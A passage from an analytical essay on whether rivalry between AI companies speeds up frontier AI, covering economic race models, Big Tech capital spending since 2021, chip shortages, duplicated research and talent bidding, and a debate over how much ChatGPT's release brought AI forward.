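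Adding labs also speeds up the race in the main version of Gan's model. Four labs would each devote 95% of their computing power to research, the model's upper limit, and finish in 14.6 months. But Gan assumes here that the danger to the industry doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, and adding more can lead each lab to do less research.

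One lab's restraint has little effect on when advanced AI arrives. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and by Gan's formula they arrive after about 20 months instead of 18. When the prize is small compared with what the labs would keep anyway, rivals respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. So the hopeful result about commitment from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn may not hold if the rewards are different.

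Full openness would end the race in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's frontier, so each would take the whole danger into account. The labs would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan assumes, though, that the shared frontier depends on the labs' average research share, so three labs that pool their findings progress no faster than one lab working alone. If they could build on each other's discoveries, openness would also speed them up. In practice, labs publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

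### When rivals can watch and respond

Gan's labs each choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms observe each other and can change speed at any time, choosing any speed from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger unless the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances.

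The result depends on the hazard of racing, converted into an equivalent constant rate λ:

| Hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | They may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − g)α | They can hold back, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

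When the hazard is in the lowest range, both firms earn more by racing together than by holding back together. They would have no reason to agree on a slower pace even if they could enforce it, so competition isn't what makes them fast. In the middle range, both would prefer a joint slowdown, but a firm that slows down while its rival never does loses its lead for little extra safety. In the highest range, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

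In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Racing firms advance the frontier at speed 1, while firms that hold back advance it at 0.5, the speed at which safety knowledge grows. Racing therefore doubles the rate of progress for as long as it lasts. If safety knowledge grew at 0.9 instead, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research thus makes restraint easier to sustain and shortens the delay it causes.

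Restraint is harder to sustain if there is a lag during which firms can hide a new capability. With g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races through a six-month lag gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed, and its rival can't undo that lead by racing afterwards. If racing would bring only a moderate danger, firms can sustain restraint only when the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on internal models could shorten this lag. But firms may still race however short the lag is, so monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation.

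*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good, so competition affects how far they go but not how fast. If firms see immediately when a rival stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it believed its rival would stay at its current level. With typical numbers from one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two evenly matched firms could continue to about 3.5. Competition wouldn't make the first 1.9 units arrive any sooner, but without it firms might never develop the rest.

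Delays in learning that a rival has stopped can make a race much more dangerous. Each firm wants to stop second so that it doesn't fall behind. If news travels fast enough, the firms go past the upper limit by an amount roughly in line with the average delay. If it travels slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm has too little confidence that its rival is rational enough to stop. Both this result and the one about hidden capabilities suggest that fast, reliable information makes a race safer, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors found that information made it more dangerous. In their model, teams use information only to decide how much to skimp on safety, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can also use it to check whether a rival is holding back.

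*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that greater danger does not slow a race. In its model, the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff but cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even a very large catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Its disagreement with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems to be about what restraint achieves. A firm gains no safety by waiting if a rival will create the same danger anyway, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the leader can lower the danger for both firms by slowing down.

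Competition can delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may wait to deploy AI so that they can learn from a rival's experience, but that an advantage to moving first can also make them deploy too early. Early deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as those of the leading AI companies appear to be.

### Comparing the baselines

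These models measure competition against different alternatives, and some of them don't concern speed at all.

| Model | Baseline | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fewer firms with the same total resources | AGI arrives sooner |
| Gan | A common rule for three labs | 51 months sooner |
| Gan | Two labs instead of three | About 10 months sooner |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both firms keep pace with safety knowledge | Up to 1/g times as fast |
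| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | A monopolist | The same speed, but development can go further |

In most of the models, rivals can go faster or further than they would choose to go together. This depends on the developers themselves fearing a disaster. If they had little to fear, a common rule that served their own interests would hardly slow them down. Competition therefore has the largest effect in these models under the assumptions that advanced AI is very dangerous and that the companies think so too.

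Other results depend on how the prize works. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about information holds only if a small lead nearly decides the race. In Gan's model, most of the 51 months depend on early arrival helping a lab win the prize. Both conditions are doubtful for AI, because a developer in second place still has customers.

The effect of the number of firms is less certain. If the pool of resources is fixed, new entrants shift those resources towards speed. If each entrant brings its own chips, as in Gan's model, the effect depends on how much danger the entrant adds. In all of these models, rivalry doesn't change total resources. Gan's computing power grows at the same rate whether the labs race or not, Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a fixed maximum speed and pay nothing for development, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn take each firm's budget as given. If companies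 also raise more money because they have rivals, competition could bring AI sooner even if nobody feared a disaster.

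## How rivalry drives spending on AI

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $155 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2023. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Rivalry very likely explains some of the increase, which many people attribute to an arms race that began with ChatGPT. But AI has also become a large and fast-growing business, and companies would want to build for it even if nobody threatened to overtake them.

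### ChatGPT as a shock

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It ran on a model from a series that had finished training early that year. Staff later told MIT Technology Review that they hadn't expected a hit, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

Google had invented the key technology, but OpenAI's success with it caught Google "entirely by surprise", according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later denied having declared a code red. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024), the investor Charles Fitzgerald's review of capital spending, says Pichai certainly should have declared one. Google hurriedly announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI research groups in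 April.

Microsoft announced a large investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, that the two companies were in advanced talks, so ChatGPT's success can't have prompted the talks. But fear of Google played a part in the partnership from early on. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to his chief executive and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. The email, which came out in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, is better evidence than most public statements because Scott wasn't writing for investors.

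New competitors also appeared in the year after ChatGPT's release. Elon Musk founded xAI, former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and a Chinese hedge fund set up DeepSeek. Amazon put $1.25 billion into Anthropic in the autumn of 2023. *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023) reports that journalists almost unanimously described Amazon as scrambling to catch up. Rivalry between cloud companies may well have raised total spending on AI in this case, since the money went to a frontier developer and Amazon might otherwise have spent it outside AI, though Anthropic might have found other investors.

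### Capital spending since 2021

Capital spending reacted more slowly. The table gives each company's total in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 73.7 | 24.6 | about 19 | 25.9 | about 143 |
| 2022 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 28.4 | 159 |
| 2023 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 41.2 | 155 |
| 2024 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 75.6 | 251 |
| 2025 | 134.7 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 118 | 416 |
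| 2026 (plans in October) | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The figures for past spending come from Fitzgerald's reviews at Platformonomics: *Follow the CAPEX* (2022), its 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, and the *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The figures for planned spending come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Meta's 2021 figure is calculated from its 2022 growth rate. Other totals for 2025 are lower: Bloomberg's is $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), and Fortune's (2026) is about $410 billion. Companies define capital spending differently, and only some include leases, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

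The totals include Amazon's spending on warehouses and its delivery network, which distorts the figures for the early years. Data centres and related equipment made up just under 40% of Amazon's capital spending in 2021, and its cloud business, AWS, made up 72% in 2025. If only AWS's share of Amazon's spending is counted, the four-company total rose by about 6% in 2023 instead of falling, then by about 75% in 2024 and 71% in 2025.

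The four companies raised their planned spending for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to $695–725 billion in April, then raised it again in July. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion in spending. Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion for the largest data-centre companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

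Fear of a rival does not seem to have changed budgets quickly. It should have raised Google's spending the most in 2023, but Google spent only 2% more than the year before, while Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, spent 45% more and Amazon and Meta made cuts. Google's spending grew during the year, with more than a third of it in the last quarter, but Platformonomics finds that the company's building took over a year to speed up materially.

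Microsoft made the first big increase in spending after ChatGPT, although Google had the most to lose. Google may have been alarmed but unable to spend much more, because data centres take years to plan and AI chips were scarce in 2023. Microsoft had started earlier, and it also had to serve hundreds of millions of monthly users from its own data centres.

### Fear, revenue and belief in scaling

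A company might build data centres because it fears a rival, because it expects customers to pay for them, or because it believes that more computing power will keep producing better AI. Each motive would increase spending, so researchers can't tell from total spending which matters most.

Fear of a rival should lead companies to build products they otherwise wouldn't, and Google's search business is a good example. According to Finance.ua, Google's management admits that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. A search monopolist with no challenger would have little reason to hurry out a product that replaces its own more profitable one, which economists call Arrow's replacement effect. Google has a strong reason to hurry, because users who want a chatbot can go to OpenAI. This is fairly clear race pressure, but Google doesn't disclose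 how much of its spending goes to AI search and how much to cloud customers.

Meta may be another company whose spending is driven by rivalry, since it has lacked a large cloud business to pay for its data centres. Its capital spending equalled 44% of its revenue in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, defended that year's budget by arguing that Meta needed it to assure its lead in AI, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose by 68% and its revenue by 26% in the third quarter of 2026, and that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. It then announced a $35 billion share offering and plans to sell up to $60 billion more. Portfolio.hu's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), citing Reuters, describes Meta's rising spending as an effort to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. But fear of rivals isn't Meta's only reason to spend. AI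 seems to have improved its advertising, and the company expects Muse, its new AI product, to become highly profitable.

Executives have often said that spending too little on AI is riskier than spending too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, when an analyst asked about the return on AI investment, Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He added that Google could find other uses for spare capacity. The same month, Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that many companies might be building too much, but that a company that fell behind would be poorly positioned for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025, he said on the *Access* podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was riskier.

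These executives were defending their budgets. TechCentral's *Big Tech's staggering AI bill* (2024) reports that in the summer of 2024 investors punished the companies for their spending, and the companies responded by planning to spend more. Pichai's argument would also make sense for a monopolist, since turning customers away can cost more than idle servers. Zuckerberg was talking about Meta's position relative to others, which is closer to race pressure.

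Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a more ambiguous remark in October 2026, saying that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". A monopolist might be able to spread it out and make customers wait, but Amazon's customers can go to Microsoft or Google.

### What revenue can explain

If revenue drives spending, companies should build most where they have run out of capacity. Recent evidence fits this well. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had risen by 48% in a year, and Google Cloud's had more than doubled.

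Frontier developers' revenue has grown even faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026, excluding Google's Gemini. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Over the same period, the four big companies' capital spending grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. With sales growing this fast, even a company without rivals would have built many data centres.

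This explanation has two problems. First, capital spending rose by 62% in 2024, when, as Platformonomics notes, AI still brought in only a small fraction of Amazon's cloud revenue. Companies were spending in the hope of future revenue, and they may have had that hope partly because their rivals did. Second, some of the revenue comes from the investors' own money. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic rents Amazon's servers, part of the investment comes back as cloud revenue.

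Revenue still covers only part of the cost. AWS had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $13 billion more than a year earlier, while Amazon spent $51 billion on AWS infrastructure. Because servers last for several years and buildings for decades, the investment could pay off if revenue keeps growing.

Competition can also raise spending when no company fears losing a race. In a textbook model, companies with equal costs choose how much to produce, and demand falls steadily as the price rises. N companies together then sell N/(N + 1) of what a perfectly competitive market would. A monopolist sells half of the competitive amount and three companies sell three quarters, so the three need 50% more capacity than the monopolist. They build more because no single company can keep prices high by holding back supply.

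### Belief in scaling

Bengio and colleagues describe the hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investments as a bet that computing power will remain important. A company that believes this might build a huge cluster even if it had no rivals and few customers. One could tell this motive from the others by looking at how companies respond when a large training run disappoints. A company that invests because it believes in scaling should cut its plans even while its rivals keep building, whereas one that invests out of fear of its rivals should wait for them to cut theirs.

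No event has cleanly tested whether rivalry drives spending on AI, and what executives say varies by company. Zuckerberg presented Meta's results as progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's results. Amazon and Google may simply have thought investors would rather hear about cloud revenue.

Belief in scaling also strengthens the fear of rivals, because a company will see a rival's larger cluster as a threat only if it thinks larger clusters produce better models. The spending therefore can't be divided cleanly between these two motives, as with the two forces in Gan's model.

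### Spending that feeds on itself

Rivalry could have a larger effect if each company's spending raises what the others must spend to keep up. Suppose each company spends a for its own reasons, plus b for every dollar that its average rival spends. If the companies are alike, each ends up spending

x = a / (1 − b)

With a = $100 billion and b = 0.25, each company spends $133 billion, a quarter of it because of its rivals. If every company has a reason to spend another $30 billion, each ends up spending $40 billion more. If b were 1 or higher, spending would keep rising until companies ran out of money or chips.

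To estimate b, researchers would need an event that changed one company's spending without giving the others news about demand or technology. ChatGPT's release doesn't qualify because it showed every company that people wanted chatbots. Microsoft's behaviour in late 2024 comes closer. It slowed construction, abandoned large leases and told investors to expect slower growth, then changed course a quarter later. The other three still planned large increases for 2025. They may have paid little attention to Microsoft, but SoftBank and others were also stepping in to build for OpenAI, so demand for data centres may just have shifted to other builders. Microsoft also spent 56% more in 2025, so its rivals had hardly any cut to respond to.

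Whatever the value of b, the four companies are now running short of spare cash. In the year to September 2026, they had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in. LaC News24 reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The spending is more than money moving from one AI company to another. S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and that analysts expect 52% by 2028.

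Investors may limit this spending. In April 2026 they sold Meta's shares over its spending plans but rewarded Alphabet and Amazon for cloud growth. In October, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day even though its cloud revenue had doubled. But the companies can't easily cut back. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, and Meta had committed to about $825 billion of future spending. A company with commitments like these would keep building for some time even if its rivals stopped.

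### When there aren't enough chips

Extra money speeds up AI only if it buys extra computing power. When chips are scarce, companies may just bid up the price of the same chips. Suppose that the supply of chips rises by ε% when their price rises by 1%. Then a 1% increase in spending buys

ε / (1 + ε) %

more chips, and the rest goes on higher prices. If ε is 0.25, which might describe a few months in which factories are full, 10% more spending buys only 1.9% more chips. If ε is 4, after suppliers have had time to expand, it buys 7.9% more. In the earlier example, a 10% increase in inputs brought AI forward by about 25 days. If the 10% is an increase in spending, the gain shrinks to 5 days in the first case and 20 in the second.

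AI companies have faced shortages throughout the boom. In 2023 Microsoft listed the supply of graphics chips among its business risks. Amazon resisted Nvidia's terms for months, then gave in to get more chips. By 2024, according to Platformonomics, electric power had become the scarcest resource, and builders also faced long waits for permits and grid connections. Memory prices rose sharply from late 2025 as AI data centres competed for supply with makers of phones and computers. In the spring of 2026, Todd found that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, though it normally falls by about 30% a year. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

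High prices eventually bring more supply. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Microsoft arranged for the restart of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Long purchase commitments also help, because guaranteed orders make it less financially risky for a supplier to build a new factory. So money that mostly raised prices in 2024 may have paid for some of the chips that arrived in 2026.

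Frontier developers can also get more chips by outbidding other users, even if the total supply is fixed. Epoch AI finds that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the world total. This can continue for a few more years at most. After that, sustaining their growth would require much faster construction worldwide, and Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

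### How much of the increase comes from rivalry?

Nobody has measured how much of the increase in spending comes from rivalry, but a rough guess is possible. The four companies plan to spend about $575 billion more in 2026 than they did in 2023, and Meta, whose spending has the weakest connection to paying customers, accounts for a fifth of the increase. If rivalry explains all of Meta's increase and none of the others', it explains about 20% of the total. This overstates rivalry's role at Meta, but it leaves out Google's defence of its search business and everything else the cloud companies do because of one another. Rivalry is unlikely to explain more than half of the increase, since cloud companies can't keep up with demand and AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than capital spending.

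So a fifth to a half seems a reasonable estimate of rivalry's contribution, with low confidence in either end. Scott's email and Google's rush into a product that earns less than the one it replaces make it much more certain that rivalry contributed something.

Without that share, the four companies would be spending roughly $440–615 billion in 2026 instead of $730 billion. If computing power for AI grows fourfold a year and would fall in proportion to spending, this would delay frontier AI by six weeks to four months. Because chips are scarce, lower spending would also reduce their price, which would shorten the delay. The delay would be longer if rivalry also makes spending grow faster every year, but it is unclear from the figures since 2023 whether it does.

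## The argument that competition moves effort around without adding speed

Even if rivalry explains a large part of the spending on AI, it may not make AI advance faster. Rival companies run the same experiments and hire each other's researchers. They use scarce chips to serve customers, and they spend money on marketing and price cuts that could have gone into research. When an event like ChatGPT's release sets off a rush of investment, much of the money might have come a few months later anyway. Most of this is reallocation, which moves money, chips or people between companies or uses without raising the total devoted to frontier progress.

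Taken far enough, the argument implies that competition slows AI development, because a single developer with all the chips and good researchers could run each experiment once and then put all its resources into the best idea.

### The same experiments, several times over

OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. Within six months Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released their own. Much of their work must have overlapped, since OpenAI kept its method secret and the others had to find out for themselves what worked.

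This kind of exploration takes up most of the computing power that goes into a new model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. A competitor who already knew what worked could match the results for a fraction of the cost, so rivals may be paying to repeat most of the work that the other $4.5 billion bought.

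Duplicated research can waste only a limited amount of time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. If all five did identical research, they would advance the frontier no faster than OpenAI could alone. A single developer with all the chips would have 3.5 times as many as OpenAI. By the head-start formula, with inputs growing fourfold a year, that developer would be about eleven months ahead.

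That is the longest delay duplication could cause on these figures, and it assumes that the single developer would have bought all 6.1 million chips. If it had bought only as many as OpenAI did, the duplicated work would have wasted money without causing any delay.

Companies also don't all try the same things. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2022 Google probably had the most powerful language model in the world, but it didn't turn it into a product. OpenAI bet on making language models much larger and training them with human feedback. In online discussions in 2023, one person guessed that without OpenAI, the world would have needed another three to seven years to develop something like ChatGPT. Another thought Google had been only about six months from releasing its own. Neither offered much evidence, and the second guess is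 about when Google would have released such a product rather than when it could have built one. But if the first guess is even roughly right, OpenAI's unusual approach saved far more time than duplicated work could have wasted.

### Bidding for researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta set out to build a new AI team, largely by hiring from its rivals. It paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers that large.

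When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Meta, the world has no more researchers than before, and it may lose some work while the newcomer settles in. The loss is probably small. If 50 out of 1,000 researchers moved in a year and each lost three months of work, the field would lose 1.25% of that year's research. The loss could be larger if the researchers who move contribute much more than average, as their pay suggests.

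The move also changes how many chips each researcher has. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, but one has 900 researchers and the other has 100. Suppose also that each company's output is proportional to the square root of the product of its researchers and its chips. If 100 people move to the smaller team, the two companies' combined output rises by about 6%, because the people who move have more chips each than before. But the larger team's output falls by about 6%. So Meta's hiring could have raised the total amount of AI research and still slowed the frontier, if the companies that lost people were the ones advancing it.

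High pay should also attract new people over time, from universities, finance and the rest of the technology industry. Based on reported headcounts, OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold, which they couldn't have done just by hiring from each other. But not all of these people are researchers, and training a researcher takes years. In 2025, Meta's offers probably did more to raise pay than to increase the supply of researchers.

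Companies can now buy some research labour in the form of AI, so a fixed supply of researchers limits them less. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

### Chips for customers or chips for research

A company cannot use a chip for research while the chip is processing a customer's question. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic have divided their spending on computing power.

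| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half (projected at $9 billion) | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion |

OpenAI's figures are Epoch AI estimates based largely on press reports. Anthropic's come from the accounts it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also gave away up to $640 million of computing power through free access to Claude in the first half of 2026.

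OpenAI's computing budget is a good example for the sceptics. Research took nearly three quarters of it in 2024 but only about half in 2025. If OpenAI had kept the earlier split, it would have had almost 50% more computing power for research in 2025, which is worth a little over three months by the head-start formula. This assumes that OpenAI could have paid for the same chips without serving so many customers.

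Anthropic did the opposite. Its revenue rose 14-fold in a year, but the share of its computing bill that went to serving customers fell from 44% to at most 27%, and its spending on computing power for research rose about fivefold. In six months it made $13.9 billion after the cost of serving customers, more than twice its computing bill for research. The operating losses reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) imply that revenue covered 35% of its operating costs in the first half of 2025 and 96% a year later, so customers now pay for most of its research.

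Investors could have paid instead of customers, as they did when Anthropic was smaller. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But investors presumably gave it that much because its sales were growing so fast, so customers helped bring in that money too.

The shortage of chips is a harder problem. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it has, and that it bought its present capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. So in the short run, customers and researchers do compete for the same chips, and revenue earned today pays for research chips that arrive a year or more later. Some of the chips that serve customers couldn't go to research anyway. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud providers host some of the developers' models, and that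 a developer may not control that capacity.

Rivalry could push a company to favour either serving customers or doing research. Customers who can't get as much access to Claude as they need may go to OpenAI this month, but they may also go there next year if OpenAI has the better model. Anthropic gave about two thirds of its computing budget to research while it was turning demand away, so it seems to worry more about next year. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A prospectus is partly a sales pitch, but investors can sue a company for misleading them in one. If Anthropic believes the claim, rivalry is moving chips towards frontier research.

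Chips also move between rivals. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, has built data centres quickly but now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. This reallocation probably speeds up progress at the frontier, because the chips go from a company in fifth place to companies nearer the front.

### Products, price cuts and marketing

Anthropic's sales and marketing costs rose 16-fold in a year. In the first half of 2026, it spent roughly $3.1 billion, or about 19% of its revenue, on marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude. That is about half what it spent on computing power for research. A monopolist would still need to tell people about its product, but it could spend much less on winning customers from others.

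Price cuts also leave less money for research, unless they bring in enough new customers. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Opus 5.5, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. But the company attributed this to both better efficiency and a lower price, and said it had kept its profit margins. Work on efficiency can also help advance frontier models, because it lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

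The pressure to ship products may have held back GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 on a larger scale but chose not to, probably because that would have taken longer and OpenAI was under market pressure to release something. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If Epoch AI is right, competition led OpenAI to release a less ambitious model sooner. The loss was probably temporary, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more computing power on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and expected OpenAI to go back to larger training runs for its next flagship model.

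### Was the investment coming anyway?

The best-known attempt to estimate ChatGPT's effect is an exchange between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka in early 2023. Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT, and Christiano had written an essay defending his work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed in the comments, arguing that ChatGPT alone was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI research because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

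Christiano thought this was unreasonable. In his view, ChatGPT had such an impact because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also objected that if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the variation in AI investment they were supposed to explain.

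Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200–500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of the total. Christiano accepted an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra investment lasted only a year. Overall, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go toward general AI much more directly than most AI spending does, which might make each dollar three to five times as effective. He also thought this money would attract further investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies.

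The head-start formula gives the following results for a lasting rise in inputs.

| Rise in inputs | Time gained if inputs grow 4.5-fold a year | Time gained if inputs double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% | 0.7–1.7 weeks | 1.5–3.7 weeks |
| 6–25% (with Habryka's multiplier) | 2–8 weeks | 4–17 weeks |
| 20% ($10 billion on top of $50 billion) | 6 weeks | 14 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is about right for a rise of 2–5%. Habryka's multiplier alone gives 8 to 16 weeks only if inputs grow slowly. If they grow fast, most of his estimate has to come from the further investment and the chance of a large change in the race.

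The last row comes from another commenter, who objected that Habryka's total was much too high and expected the major companies to put about $50 billion into AI in 2023. That seems more realistic, given that the four big technology companies' total capital spending that year was $155 billion. If the total was $50 billion, an extra $10 billion gains 6 to 14 weeks without any multiplier. So the same $10 billion could support either man's estimate, and they disagreed mainly about whether ChatGPT had caused that extra spending.

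Both guesses were made before most of the spending took place. Epoch AI credits ChatGPT with starting the boom and notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. The four companies' capital spending rose by $96 billion in 2024 alone, so $10 billion now looks small. But a larger boom doesn't make ChatGPT more important if GPT-4 would have started the same boom. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If everything that followed had happened 15 weeks later, AI would be at most 15 weeks behind where it is now, and probably less, because OpenAI and Google already had enough money to keep working at close to full speed in the meantime.

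Estimates from later years are scarce. In another online discussion in 2023, one person guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mainly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Someone else replied that releasing a product a few months early is very different from bringing transformative AI forward by the same amount. The first person answered that the gains would compound, since an early release attracts money and talent that speed up the next step.

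These guesses are also about what would have happened if OpenAI had released one product later or if one company hadn't existed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have been rivals without ChatGPT. The rough estimate that rivalry accounts for a fifth to a half of the increase in the big four's spending since 2023 covers everything the companies do in response to one another, so it implies a larger effect, of six weeks to four months.

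Whether the gains compound matters more than the size of the first shock. Consider a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's inputs, when inputs grow fourfold a year. A one-off 5% rise in inputs would bring it less than two weeks closer, while a lasting increase to 4.2-fold growth would bring it nearly nine weeks closer.

Growth in spending hasn't slowed yet, as it should have if companies had only spent early what they meant to spend later. The big four's capital spending rose slightly faster in 2025 than in 2024, and their plans for 2026 imply a rise of 73–78%. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Rising revenue alone could explain this growth, and the figures are also consistent with the whole boom having just begun a few months early. But they are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT merely moved a fixed amount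 of investment from one year to another.

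## Earlier release versus earlier capability, and what happens to testing

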